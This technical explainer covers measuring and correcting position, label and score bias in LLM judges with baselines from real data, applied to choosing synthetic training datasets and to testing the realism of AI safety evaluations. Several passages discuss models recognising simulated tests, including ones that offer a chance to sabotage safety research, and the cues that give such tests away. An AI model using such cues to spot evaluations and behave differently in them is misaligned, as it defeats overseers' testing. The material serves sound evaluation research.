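# Correcting an LLM judge's position, label and score bias with baselines from real data

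## Why a judge's scores need a baseline

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or labels a piece of text, or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4, when grading chatbot answers, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

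The judge here decides whether an item comes from real or synthetic data, which is a narrower task than grading quality, as most judges do. A known-real input is an item that we know is real, such as a query that a customer typed or a transcript of someone using a product. A synthetic input is an item that a model or a simulation produced. The judge reads one of these and answers a question such as "how likely is this sample to come from the real dataset?", on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The raw score is that answer stored as a number from 0 to 4.

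A raw score depends on the judge as well as on the item. Some judges answer "likely" to nearly everything. One remedy is to ask the same judge the same question about inputs known to be real, then compare its other scores with its average score on those inputs.

### Two uses

The question comes up, for example, when teams choose training data. Teams often train on model-generated examples when real ones are expensive to collect or restricted by privacy rules. They may have a dozen candidate datasets from different generators and prompts, and picking the largest is unreliable because larger synthetic datasets sometimes make the trained model worse.

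Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, turned this choice into a formal problem, Synthetic Dataset Quality Estimation. It starts from $K$ synthetic datasets and a small set $U_r$ of real inputs without labels: the questions, say, but not the correct answers. The best dataset is the one that yields the best model on real data:

$$D_s^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{D_s^{(k)}} M\big(f(\cdot\,;\theta_k),\, D_e\big)$$

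Here $f(\cdot\,;\theta_k)$ is the model trained on synthetic dataset $k$, and $M$ is its performance on the evaluation data $D_e$, such as accuracy. Nobody in this position can compute the formula directly, because it requires $K$ rounds of training and the labelled real data that is missing. SynQuE therefore defines the task as finding a proxy, a function $Q(D_s^{(k)}, U_r)$ that needs only the synthetic data and the few unlabelled real inputs, and that gives higher scores to datasets that would train better models.

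A good proxy can considerably improve the choice of dataset. In one of Chen and Zhong's tests (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), models learned to turn plain questions about an app store into database queries. Their accuracy averaged 30.4% across all the candidate datasets and 38.4% across the three that the best proxies ranked highest. Those proxies were statistical distances and used no judge. The proxy that does use a judge, LENS (LLM-Evaluated Normalized Score), is the fullest statement of the baseline method.

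The other use is in safety testing. Before releasing a model, developers put it into simulated situations to see whether it misbehaves. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model plays the user and invents the result of every command, while the model under test responds. The findings apply to real use only if the tested model behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Researchers can count how often a model remarks that it is being tested, but a model can also notice and not mention it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats such remarks as a lower bound on awareness. Asking a model directly to tell tests from real use probably comes closer to an upper bound, and it makes the model a judge of what is real and what is synthetic.

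Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They summarised tasks from logs of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran the same tasks through their simulation. They then asked several Claude models which transcript of a pair came from an evaluation. Most did worse than chance, and the best reached 62%. However, when the simulated task gave the model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, the judges again picked out the simulation. In their reasoning, the models often cited how sensitive the situation was compared with the ordinary work in the logs. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness driven by an unconvincing environment. The distinction matters when interpreting a judge's score, because making the simulated tool outputs more realistic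 will not make an unusual task look ordinary.

Results of this kind already inform release decisions. OpenAI has used insights from simulated deployments when deciding on mitigations and deployment, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

### Score, label and position bias

Score bias is a tendency to favour certain scores whatever the input. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models grade answers from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score to more than half of them, and a small Mistral model gave more 4s than human raters did. (Li and colleagues call this "scoring tendency" and use "scoring bias" for the shift in scores when someone edits the prompt, for instance by listing the score descriptions in reverse order.) *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which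 models instead avoided the extremes of the scale. Because judges favour different scores, a general rule such as "subtract half a point" won't work, and someone has to measure the bias of the particular judge being used.

Label bias is a preference for one label, or agreement with two labels that exclude each other. In Chen and Zhong's example, a judge answers "very likely" both when asked how likely an item is to belong to dataset A and when asked the same about dataset B.

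The prompt can also cause label bias. Ahmad (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had the same model judge the same answers to questions about videos, and varied only how many of the examples in the prompt ended in "Yes" and how many in "No". When most of the examples ended in "Yes", the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 30 points on one benchmark and 20 on another. When most ended in "No", there was no matching drop. A measurement of bias made with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

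Position bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by the order in which items appear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) counts it among the most studied biases of LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by generating two very similar answers to each question and showing them to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases. Claude-v1 did so in only 23.8%, and in 75% it chose whichever answer came first.

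Newer judges also have position bias. In *Measuring eval awareness*, Menon showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of transcripts, each with one from a simulated test and one from real use. The model called one transcript "a carefully constructed evaluation" when it was shown first, but judged the same text to be genuine research work when it was shown second. Menon's judges favoured the second position, whereas most of those in the 2023 study favoured the first.

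LENS has a form of this that Chen and Zhong call order bias. Before scoring, a model writes a rubric to guide the judge, listing similarities and differences between the real and synthetic datasets. The differences it lists can change a lot when the order of the two datasets is swapped.

### What "likely" means

Suppose a judge gives a batch of synthetic queries an average raw score of 3, which corresponds to "likely". Whether that is a good result depends on how the same judge scores known-real queries. If those average 3.8, the synthetic queries fall visibly short. If they average 3.0, the judge has found no difference on average. If they average only 2.0, the judge rates synthetic queries as more likely to be real than actual real queries, perhaps because the synthetic ones are tidier or more typical.

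A baseline is the judge's average raw score on a reference set of known-real inputs, for one exact form of the question. If the label in the question, the rubric or the examples in the prompt change, the old baseline no longer applies, for the reason Ahmad's experiment shows. LENS divides each raw score by its baseline, so a result of 1 means the item scored like the average real item.

The meaning of a judge's score can depend heavily on its baseline, as a large comparison at OpenAI shows. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real traffic or evaluations. It classified 5.12% of about 224,000 simulated conversations as evaluations, and 5.38% of about 300,000 real ones. Without the second figure, the first would suggest that the model could recognize about one simulation in twenty. Many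 of the misclassified real conversations seem to have come from people informally trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with school assignments, which do look like tests. The model therefore flagged simulated conversations no more often than real ones, whereas it flagged 98.9% to 100% of traditional evaluations. The close match between simulated and real conversations is less surprising given that the simulation kept the real users' messages and regenerated only the model's next reply.

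Smaller studies have found the same false alarms. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). It confidently rated some real Claude Code sessions as tests. Its ratings of real transcripts clustered near both ends of the scale, so a single low score from this judge is weak evidence that anything is wrong with the transcript.

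### The judge's error as a measure of distance

A proxy for SynQuE must give one number for a whole dataset. LENS bases this number on an older idea in machine learning, that two datasets are close if a good discriminator cannot separate them. A discriminator is anything that sorts items into "real" and "synthetic", and its error is the share of items it misclassifies. With equal numbers of each, an error near 50% is no better than chance, and an error near zero means the datasets differ in some way the discriminator can detect.

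Chen and Zhong take the idea from a 2006 paper by Shai Ben-David and colleagues on models that learn from one kind of data and then have to work on another. The theory there puts a ceiling on a model's error on the new data. The ceiling is made up of its error on the training data plus a term for how far apart the two kinds of data are. A synthetic dataset that lies closer to the real one therefore lowers the ceiling, although it does not guarantee a better model. The usual way to estimate the distance is to train a small classifier on the two datasets and compute what Chen and Zhong define as

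$$\text{PAD} = 1 - 2\mathcal{E}$$

where PAD stands for Proxy-A-Distance and $\mathcal{E}$ is the classifier's error. An error of 0.5 gives a distance of 0, an error of 0.1 gives 0.8, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

LENS replaces the classifier with an LLM judge that uses a rubric. The classifier needs each item as a fixed-length list of numbers, and a long record, such as a web-browsing session with dozens of page descriptions, loses much of its detail when converted to that form. A judge can read the record without this conversion, but it has biases that can be mistaken for resemblance.

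The judge in the earlier example gives real queries an average score of 3.8 and synthetic queries 3.0. If every item that scores 3 or more counts as "real", and scores vary little around those averages, nearly all items are classified as real. On a balanced set the error is then about 50%, the same as for two identical datasets. Dividing the synthetic average by the real baseline reveals the difference that the threshold misses, because 3.0 / 3.8 is about 0.79, clearly below 1.

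If a judge gives both groups 3.0, either the datasets are alike or the judge is not good enough to tell them apart, and dividing the scores won't show which. The approach depends on a good judge, and judges vary enormously. Jones, who replicated versions of the Turing test, points out that such a test also tests the judge, and found that language models were significantly worse than people at telling human from AI conversation. More recent models are much better at spotting simulated tests, but some are still far better than others. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the simulated audit more realistic than the real transcript in 66% of pairs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 3%. (Each model judged audits of itself, so the transcripts differed as well as the judges.) A high error rate from a single weak judge is therefore poor evidence that the datasets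 are alike.

A low error shows that a difference exists, but the difference may be trivial. When Kissane and colleagues asked a judge to find one simulated transcript among many real ones, its reasoning sometimes mentioned that the simulated one was much longer, a difference that came from which real transcripts they happened to choose.

### The procedure

1. Collect known-real inputs of the same kind as the synthetic ones, and hold some back for checking.
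2. Fix the exact wording of each question, and put it to the judge about both the real and the synthetic inputs.
3. Look for score and label bias in the answers about real inputs, and swap the order of presentation to expose position bias.
4. Average the real inputs' raw scores separately for each form of the question. These averages are the baselines.
5. Divide each synthetic input's raw scores by the matching baselines, with a minimum value (the epsilon floor) in place of any baseline too small to divide by safely. Then combine the results across labels and orders.
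6. If the judge compares pairs, run some pairs in which both items are real.
7. Use the held-back real inputs to test whether the correction helped, and try another if it did not.

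## Choosing the real inputs and collecting the raw scores

LENS uses one language model to write the rubric and another, which can be smaller, as the judge. Chen and Zhong suggest a reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 or o4-mini for the rubric. The judges in their main results are Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

### Writing the rubric

The model that writes the rubric reads a sample of real inputs and, in most tasks, an equally large sample of synthetic ones, labeled only "dataset A" and "dataset B" in the prompt. It first lists 10 ways in which B resembles A. Given that list, it then adds 10 ways in which B differs from A. After the dataset names are swapped, it lists 10 more differences. The finished rubric has one list of similarities and two lists of differences, $C_{s,r}$ for how the synthetic data differ from the real and $C_{r,s}$ for how the real data differ from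 the synthetic.

One test task was to label financial headlines as bullish, bearish or neutral. In Chen and Zhong's sample rubric, $C_{s,r}$ contains the point "Dataset B contains no social media tags/hashtags", where B is the synthetic set. $C_{r,s}$, where B is the real set, contains "Dataset B includes headlines without stock tickers". Some points in one list have a counterpart in the other, but many don't. Exchange-traded funds appear only in the first list, and foreign company names only in the second. LENS keeps both lists to try to offset this order bias.

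Some points are more useful to a judge than others. Someone reading a single headline can check it for hashtags, but not whether its dataset covers exchange-traded funds more often. The prompt specifies that points must apply to every sample, but the model's points don't always do so.

A point can also be wrong, because the model generalises from the samples it happened to see. Other methods for describing differences between datasets check for this. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), GPT-3 proposed 60 differences between two collections of text. Many were no more common in one collection than in the other, so a second model tested them and a significance test removed the failures. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) used a similar method and tested the proposals on held-out pairs of sentences. The check in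 *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is the simplest to copy. A judge marks whether each document has the property, and a difference counts as valid if the property's rates in the two datasets are more than 1% apart.

LENS goes from writing the rubric to scoring without checking the rubric. A check is practical if it uses a sample. Testing 20 differences on 50 real and 50 synthetic items takes 2,000 short judge calls and would at least catch differences that are plainly false.

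### Four scores for each item

The judge reads the similarities, one of the two lists of differences, and one item. It then rates how likely the item is to come from dataset A, or from dataset B, on the 0-to-4 scale, where 2 means "unsure". Two labels and two lists of differences make four questions:

| Raw score | Differences shown | Real dataset's name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_{r\mid C_{s,r}}$ | synthetic from real | A | How likely is it from A? |
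| $g_{s\mid C_{s,r}}$ | synthetic from real | A | How likely is it from B? |
| $g_{r\mid C_{r,s}}$ | real from synthetic | B | How likely is it from B? |
| $g_{s\mid C_{r,s}}$ | real from synthetic | B | How likely is it from A? |

In the subscripts, $r$ and $s$ before the bar stand for "real" and "synthetic". The judge never sees those words in the question. Because the names are swapped, a judge that merely prefers the letter A will favour the real dataset under one list and the synthetic dataset under the other.

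The judge scores the real inputs with the same four questions, since those scores supply the baselines. A synthetic dataset of 999 headlines takes 3,996 calls and a reference set of 200 real headlines takes 800, for a total of 4,796. The rubric depends on the synthetic dataset, so the judge has to score the real headlines again for every candidate dataset. With 32 candidates, the total is 153,472 calls.

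| Task | Real inputs | Synthetic items per dataset | Judge calls per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 200 | 999 | 4,796 |
| Database queries | 30 | 1,000 | 4,120 |
| Image classification | 100 | 1,500 | 6,400 |
| Web navigation | 20 | 54–80 | 296–400 |

These calls are short. On a single graphics card, Chen and Zhong's 7B judge took about 90 seconds per headline dataset and the 32B judge about 270. Computing the statistical distances took roughly 6 to 8 seconds, most of it spent converting the text to numbers.

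### Whether the rubric helps, and how long it should be

Chen and Zhong assess a proxy by its Spearman correlation with task performance. This compares the ranking of the candidate datasets by proxy score with their ranking by how well the trained models did. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they are exactly opposite.

On the headlines, adding a rubric raised the correlation from .23 to .25 with the 7B judge and from .32 to .38 with the 32B judge. These are small gains. The Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not just their order, rose more clearly, from .21 to .33 and from .13 to .26. Chen and Zhong also varied the number of points with the 7B judge:

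| Points per list | Headlines (Spearman) | Database queries (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .14 | .38 |
| 10 | .25 | .33 |
| 15 | −.06 | .23 |

Chen and Zhong recommend 10 points as a compromise. Fifteen points gave the worst results on both tasks, perhaps because a model that must find 15 differences starts to list accidental ones. The choice between 5 and 10 is much less certain. They repeated their main experiments with five random draws of real inputs, and with this judge the correlation had a standard deviation of .23 on the headlines and .39 on the database queries. Most of the differences in the table are smaller than these standard deviations.

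### How many real inputs

With 100 real headlines, the correlation between LENS and task performance was −.13, so its ranking was slightly worse than chance. With 200, the correlation was .38. The correlations for the statistical distances barely changed. Proxy-A-Distance, for example, went from .47 to .53. On the database queries, the correlation for LENS averaged .28 with 25 real questions and .57 with 50.

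More real inputs clearly seem to help, but the exact figures are uncertain. The main experiment reached .46 with 30 database questions. Luck probably contributed to the improvement over 25 questions, since five extra questions are unlikely to account for most of it. Each database had only eight candidate datasets to rank, and even with the 32B judge the correlation had a standard deviation of about .22 between draws. The headline result is more reliable, with 32 candidates and a standard deviation of .09 at 200 inputs.

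Another reason the database figures may look better than a user's would is that the reference questions come from the same real data on which Chen and Zhong test the trained models. The app-store database has only 60 real questions, so a reference set of 50 covers five-sixths of the test questions, though without their answers. A team that collects 50 customer queries has seen a far smaller share of what its customers will ask.

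The experiments also don't show whether the additional inputs help mainly by improving the rubric or the baseline. More inputs give the rubric writer more to work from and reduce the baseline's sampling error. An average over 100 headlines is already fairly stable, so on that task the additional inputs probably help mainly by improving the rubric.

Chen and Zhong argue that LENS needs fewer real inputs on complex tasks. They cite web navigation, where it used 20 per site. LENS beat the statistical distances there, but its correlation was only .15, which is weak support for using so few. For short texts, 200 is the smallest number that has produced a decent result. A team with fewer should draw several subsets and check whether its candidates rank the same on each.

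### Which real inputs

The reference set defines what counts as "real", so its peculiarities carry over to the result. Chen and Zhong warn that if the real sample contains historical or representational biases, a proxy based on similarity will score synthetic datasets that share them higher. They advise auditing the sample first.

Safety researchers often have little real data to choose from. Kissane and colleagues first compared simulated coding audits with 25 transcripts of the first author's own Claude Code sessions. The stakes in these sessions were lower than in a typical audit, so a judge could do well by picking the more alarming transcript as the simulated one. They therefore built a second set of 30 real transcripts: ten from Claude Code, ten harmful requests from WildChat (a public collection of real chatbot conversations), and ten WildChat conversations with users in unusual or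 vulnerable situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the harmful requests least realistic, although all three groups were real. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this tendency.

Ordinary coding sessions are therefore a poor baseline for a simulated sabotage scenario. The judge would mark the scenario down for its subject, and dividing by a baseline from harmless sessions would leave that penalty in place. A better reference set contains real transcripts with similar stakes, if any exist, and should come from more than one person. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* used 20 WildChat transcripts and 20 Claude Code transcripts from fellows of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

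Menon matched the real transcripts to the simulated ones on topic and length. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched WildChat for multi-step technical work with real back-and-forth, excluding fiction, general-knowledge questions and conversations of fewer than four turns. The final set had ten transcripts. Menon cut the simulated transcripts off at 75,000 characters, then checked by hand that the cut had not removed giveaways such as a shutdown alert, since losing those would make the simulation look more realistic than it was. The cap reduced the difference in length, but the real transcripts were still shorter.

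How closely the real inputs should match the synthetic ones depends on the purpose. In a safety test, the designers choose the task and want to know whether anything about the simulated environment reveals that it isn't real. Using real transcripts with the same task and similar length keeps differences in task and length out of that comparison. When choosing training data, a difference in topic may be what matters. If real headlines include political news and the synthetic ones don't, a model trained on the synthetic ones will be unprepared for political news, and using only real financial headlines as the reference set would hide the problem.

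A milder option is to tell the rubric writer what to ignore. Chen and Zhong's prompt for images includes lighting, background and composition, and excludes resolution and size. The judge still receives the image, though, and may detect its size.

Well-known datasets are risky to use as reference sets. Chen and Zhong chose a specialised collection of financial tweets because language models have often seen the standard benchmarks in training. A judge that recognises a real item from its training data will rate it as real for that reason, which gives it an advantage no synthetic item can have. WildChat is also public, so private logs are safer if a team has them.

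### Keeping the rubric's inputs out of the baseline

As Chen and Zhong describe it, LENS gives a set of real inputs, $U_r$, to the rubric writer and uses the judge's average score on the same set as the baseline. The dataset sizes are consistent with this. The headline rubric uses 200 real headlines, and the whole reference set is 200. The instructions for their code give the rubric and scoring stages separate random seeds but don't mention splitting the inputs between them. Different seeds wouldn't guarantee separate inputs, since two independent draws of 30 from the 60 app-store questions would share 15 on average.

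Statisticians call the resulting error optimism. A model looks more accurate on the data used to build it than on new data. A rubric likewise describes the headlines it came from a little better than other headlines from the same source. If several of the 200 happen to be about dividends, the rubric may list dividends as a mark of real data, and those headlines will then score well for "real".

Suppose the 200 headlines average 3.4 for the label "real", while fresh real headlines would average 3.1. A synthetic dataset that also averages 3.1 is as good as real by this measure, but dividing its average by the baseline of 3.4 gives 0.91, which makes it seem worse. The synthetic headlines add to the error because 200 of the 999 were also used to write the rubric and are therefore easier to recognise as synthetic.

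Each candidate has its own rubric, and some rubrics will fit their samples more closely than others, so candidates may lose different amounts and the ranking could change. The effect is probably small for a rubric of 10 general points and a sample of 200 headlines. It could be much larger with 20 web-navigation tasks, where the rubric writer also sees every synthetic item that the judge later scores. Oddly, Chen and Zhong do use held-out data for Proxy-A-Distance, measuring the classifier's error on 20% of the data.

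In *Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026), the judge rates a synthetic record, such as a hospital admission, from 1 to 5 after reading the most similar real records. For the baseline, it rates real records from a held-out 20% that can never serve as references. Otherwise, a real record could be selected as its own reference, and the judge would be rating an exact copy of a record it had just been told was real. The held-out real records averaged 4.4 (the abstract gives 4.7), against 3.8 for Amalgam's synthetic ones. The comparison may still favor the synthetic records, because the generator also worked from similar real records, possibly the same ones the judge later read.

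The simplest remedy for LENS is to write the rubric from one part of the real inputs, measure the baseline on another, and hold back a third part for checking. This is a problem when real inputs are scarce, because LENS did badly with 100 headlines. A team can make better use of a small set by splitting it in half, writing a rubric from each half, measuring each rubric's baseline on the other half, and averaging the two results. This doubles the number of judge calls, and each rubric is still based on only half the real inputs.

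### One baseline per configuration

LENS uses a new rubric for each synthetic dataset and four questions per dataset, so the 32 headline datasets require 128 baselines. A different scale or judge model would need a new set of baselines.

Even a small change of wording can matter. Chen and Zhong added one sentence to the judge's prompt, telling it to answer "unsure" if a headline seemed made up. The correlation with task performance rose from .28 to .53 with Ministral-8B as the judge, but fell from .25 to .15 with Qwen2.5-7B. The instruction moves some answers to the middle of the scale, and how many depends on how often the judge classifies headlines as made up, so a baseline from the old prompt would be wrong by a different amount for each model.

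A baseline from single ratings can't correct a pairwise comparison, because a judge's preferences can change with the format. When Menon's judges scored transcripts one at a time, every real transcript got a higher average score than every simulated one, but the same judges sometimes preferred the simulation when they saw the transcripts in pairs.

Each baseline is worth storing with the exact model version, full prompt, rubric and list of real inputs used to produce it. If the provider updates the model, the judge has to score the same inputs again before anyone compares new scores with old ones.

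## Measuring score bias and label bias before correcting them

A baseline is an average and can obscure how a judge uses its scale, so it helps to count the individual scores first. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale that allowed half points. All 15 of its scores on the cross-graded answers were either 3.5 or 7.5, but its mean over the full set of 150 gradings was 5.03, well away from both.

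### Counting how often the judge uses each score

The count needs both known-real items and obvious fakes. The fakes should be of the same kind as the synthetic data but have obvious faults, such as a headline with an unfilled "[COMPANY]" slot. A judge that rates real items "likely" to be real may be right, but if it also rates the obvious fakes "likely", it favours that answer whatever the input.

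Testing a judge only on real items can make a poor judge look accurate. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

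The scores below are invented. A judge rated ten real headlines (R1 to R10) and ten obvious fakes (F1 to F10) with the same rubric, once for the label "real" and once for the label "synthetic".

| Real item | "Real" | "Synthetic" | Sum | Fake item | "Real" | "Synthetic" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | F1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| R2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | F2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| R3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | F3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
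| R4 | 3 | 3 | 6 | F4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| R5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | F5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| R6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | F6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| R7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | F7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| R8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | F8 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| R9 | 2 | 3 | 5 | F9 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| R10 | 3 | 3 | 6 | F10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Counting the same invented scores by level gives:

| Raw score | "Real", real items | "Real", fakes | "Synthetic", real items | "Synthetic", fakes |
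|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (very unlikely) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (unlikely) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 (unsure) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (likely) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 (very likely) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The judge answered "likely" (a score of 3) 23 times out of 40. That count alone doesn't prove bias, since real items should score high for "real". But the judge rated seven of the ten real headlines and six of the ten fake ones "likely" to be real, so a 3 does very little to distinguish them. A 4 is more informative, because the judge never gave one to the wrong label.

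Ten items per group are enough to show the method but too few to rely on. A share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten items and 5 with a hundred.

An empty row may come from the prompt. The shortened prompt in the body of Chen and Zhong's paper omits "unlikely", leaving only four answers for scores that run from 0 to 4. A judge given that list could never give a 1 and would have to score mild doubts as "unsure" or "very unlikely".

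A judge sometimes gives almost every item the same score. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which compared judges' scores with workers' own ratings, a Llama judge gave nearly every item an 8. No baseline can help with such a judge, because dividing 8 by an average of 8 gives 1 for every item, real or fake.

### How the printed scale affects the scores

Judge prompts often list each score with a description of what earns it. This list is also called a rubric, but it is unrelated to the LENS rubric of similarities and differences. To test how much the list's presentation matters, Li and colleagues had five judges score about 5,400 responses from four benchmarks (BiGGen Bench, FLASK, MT Bench and Vicuna Bench), then changed one feature of the prompt and counted how many scores changed. The ranges below cover all four benchmarks, except in the last row, which covers only BiGGen Bench and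 FLASK.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: scores changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions listed from 5 down to 1 | 20.0–23.6% | 32.2–46.2% |
| Descriptions in random order | 19.4–28.4% | 34.4–36.8% |
| Letters A to E for the scores | 18.2–19.7% | 28.4–36.9% |
| Roman numerals for the scores | 15.6–23.1% | 30.9–40.3% |
| A reference answer marked 5 added | 45.5–45.6% | 36.5–40.5% |

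Most of the changes were small. Reordering the descriptions or renaming the scores moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.16 to 0.34 points on average. For every judge except Qwen3-8B, these edits left the overall distribution of scores largely unchanged. The number of items given each score can therefore look the same under two prompts even though a fifth of the individual scores differ.

Adding the reference answer marked 5 changed the most GPT-4o scores, but it also brought the judges' scores closest to those of human raters, so a changed score isn't necessarily a worse one. Reference answers with lower marks were more harmful, pulling the scores of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges towards the mark on the reference. Li and colleagues began the study after noticing in their own work that one example of a 4-point answer shifted the scores of unrelated answers. Similarly, a prompt with a single example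 rated "likely" could well produce the cluster of 3s in the invented table.

A judge can also favour a score because of its place in the list. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six judges from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families. The items came from MT-Bench, Vicuna-Bench, HANNA (stories) and SummEval (news summaries). Each judge scored every item ten times, with the five score descriptions in a different order each time. The orders were 1-2-3-4-5, its four rotations (2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the reverse of each. Every score appears twice in every place, so a judge that bases its choice only on the descriptions should choose each place about 20% of the time.

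On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, at 27.8% against 16.8% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All three models had the same prompts, so the direction of the preference depends on the model.

To separate this preference from a preference for the score itself, Xu and colleagues fitted the model

$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s$$

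Here $u_{i\ell s}$ is how strongly the judge favours score $\ell$ for item $i$ when that score appears in place $s$. The term $\gamma_{i\ell}$ depends on the item's content, $\beta_\ell$ is the judge's general preference for the score, and $\alpha_s$ is its preference for the place. Score bias in Chen and Zhong's sense corresponds to $\beta_\ell$. The place had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 24 combinations of judge and dataset.

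A team can do a rougher version with 50 items by reversing the list of answer options and counting the judge's answers again. The judge is biased toward the label if its answers still cluster on "likely", and toward the position if they move to "unlikely", which is now fourth in the list.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human raters. Averaging over three gave 70% of that improvement, and repeating a single order ten times gave only 8%. For judges with little preference to begin with, the improvement was often too small to detect.

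The strength of a judge's preference also varies with the length of the scale. Gemma-3-27B's preference was about twice as strong with nine scores as with five, and five of the six judges had their weakest preference with three or five scores. LENS's five levels are a reasonable choice in this respect.

### Counting contradictory labels

If an item must come from one of two datasets, the judge's scores for the two labels should sum to about 4 on the 0-to-4 scale. For example, "very likely" for one label should go with "very unlikely" for the other, and "unsure" with "unsure". A simple definition of a contradiction is a score of 3 or more for both labels, or of 1 or less for both.

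In the invented table, the judge scored both labels 3 or higher for four real items and six fake ones. It never scored both labels 1 or lower. The two scores for an item sum to 5.35 on average, so this judge tends to agree with whichever label the question names.

The two scores have to sum to 4 only if the judge is told that one of the labels must apply. A headline with an unfilled slot may resemble neither dataset, in which case "very unlikely" is a sensible answer for both. With the shortened LENS prompt, the judge rates how likely the sample is to come from the named dataset, but isn't told that it must come from one of the two. Adding that sentence to the prompt makes the test fairer but requires new baselines.

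A preference for the letter A needs a separate test. A higher score for A under both of LENS's lists of differences could mean that the judge favors the letter, but one list may also be more convincing. To isolate the letter's effect, a team can keep one list, swap "A" and "B" throughout the prompt, and score the same items again.

### Label preferences in current models

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a test much like the sum of 4, using probabilities that should sum to 1. They told the model that exactly one of three possible labels applied to each of 160 items. For each label, they asked whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was not correct, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

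Measured by the probability it assigned to "yes" as its next word, Qwen3.8-27B answered "no" to both questions in 196 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, the preference reversed, with "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. The check for label bias should therefore collect answers in exactly the same way as the scoring itself.

A model may answer "no" because it prefers the word, its place among the printed options, or rejecting things. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these preferences by asking ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about moral dilemmas. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action and others whether it opposed the action, with "yes" printed first or last. Another version used A and B as the answers. The results run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference.

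Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest yes-no bias, at −0.91. Of this, −0.70 was a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 a preference for the answer printed last. Turning reasoning on moved the total 0.70 closer to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a bias of only −0.08 on the yes-no questions, but in the A/B version it had a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative answer, whichever letter stood for it.

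That kind of preference is a particular problem for LENS because its questions about both labels invite the judge to affirm something. Swapping the names A and B doesn't remove the preference, but the preference shows up in the sums.

The preference can favor either answer, so its direction has to be measured. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts and replaced choices such as "valid or void?" with yes-or-no questions such as "is this clause valid?". In English, this raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant that they agreed. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found some models strongly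 inclined to "yes" and others to "no".

### Constant and varying preferences

A baseline is one number per question, so it can remove only a preference that affects every item alike, and many preferences depend on the item.

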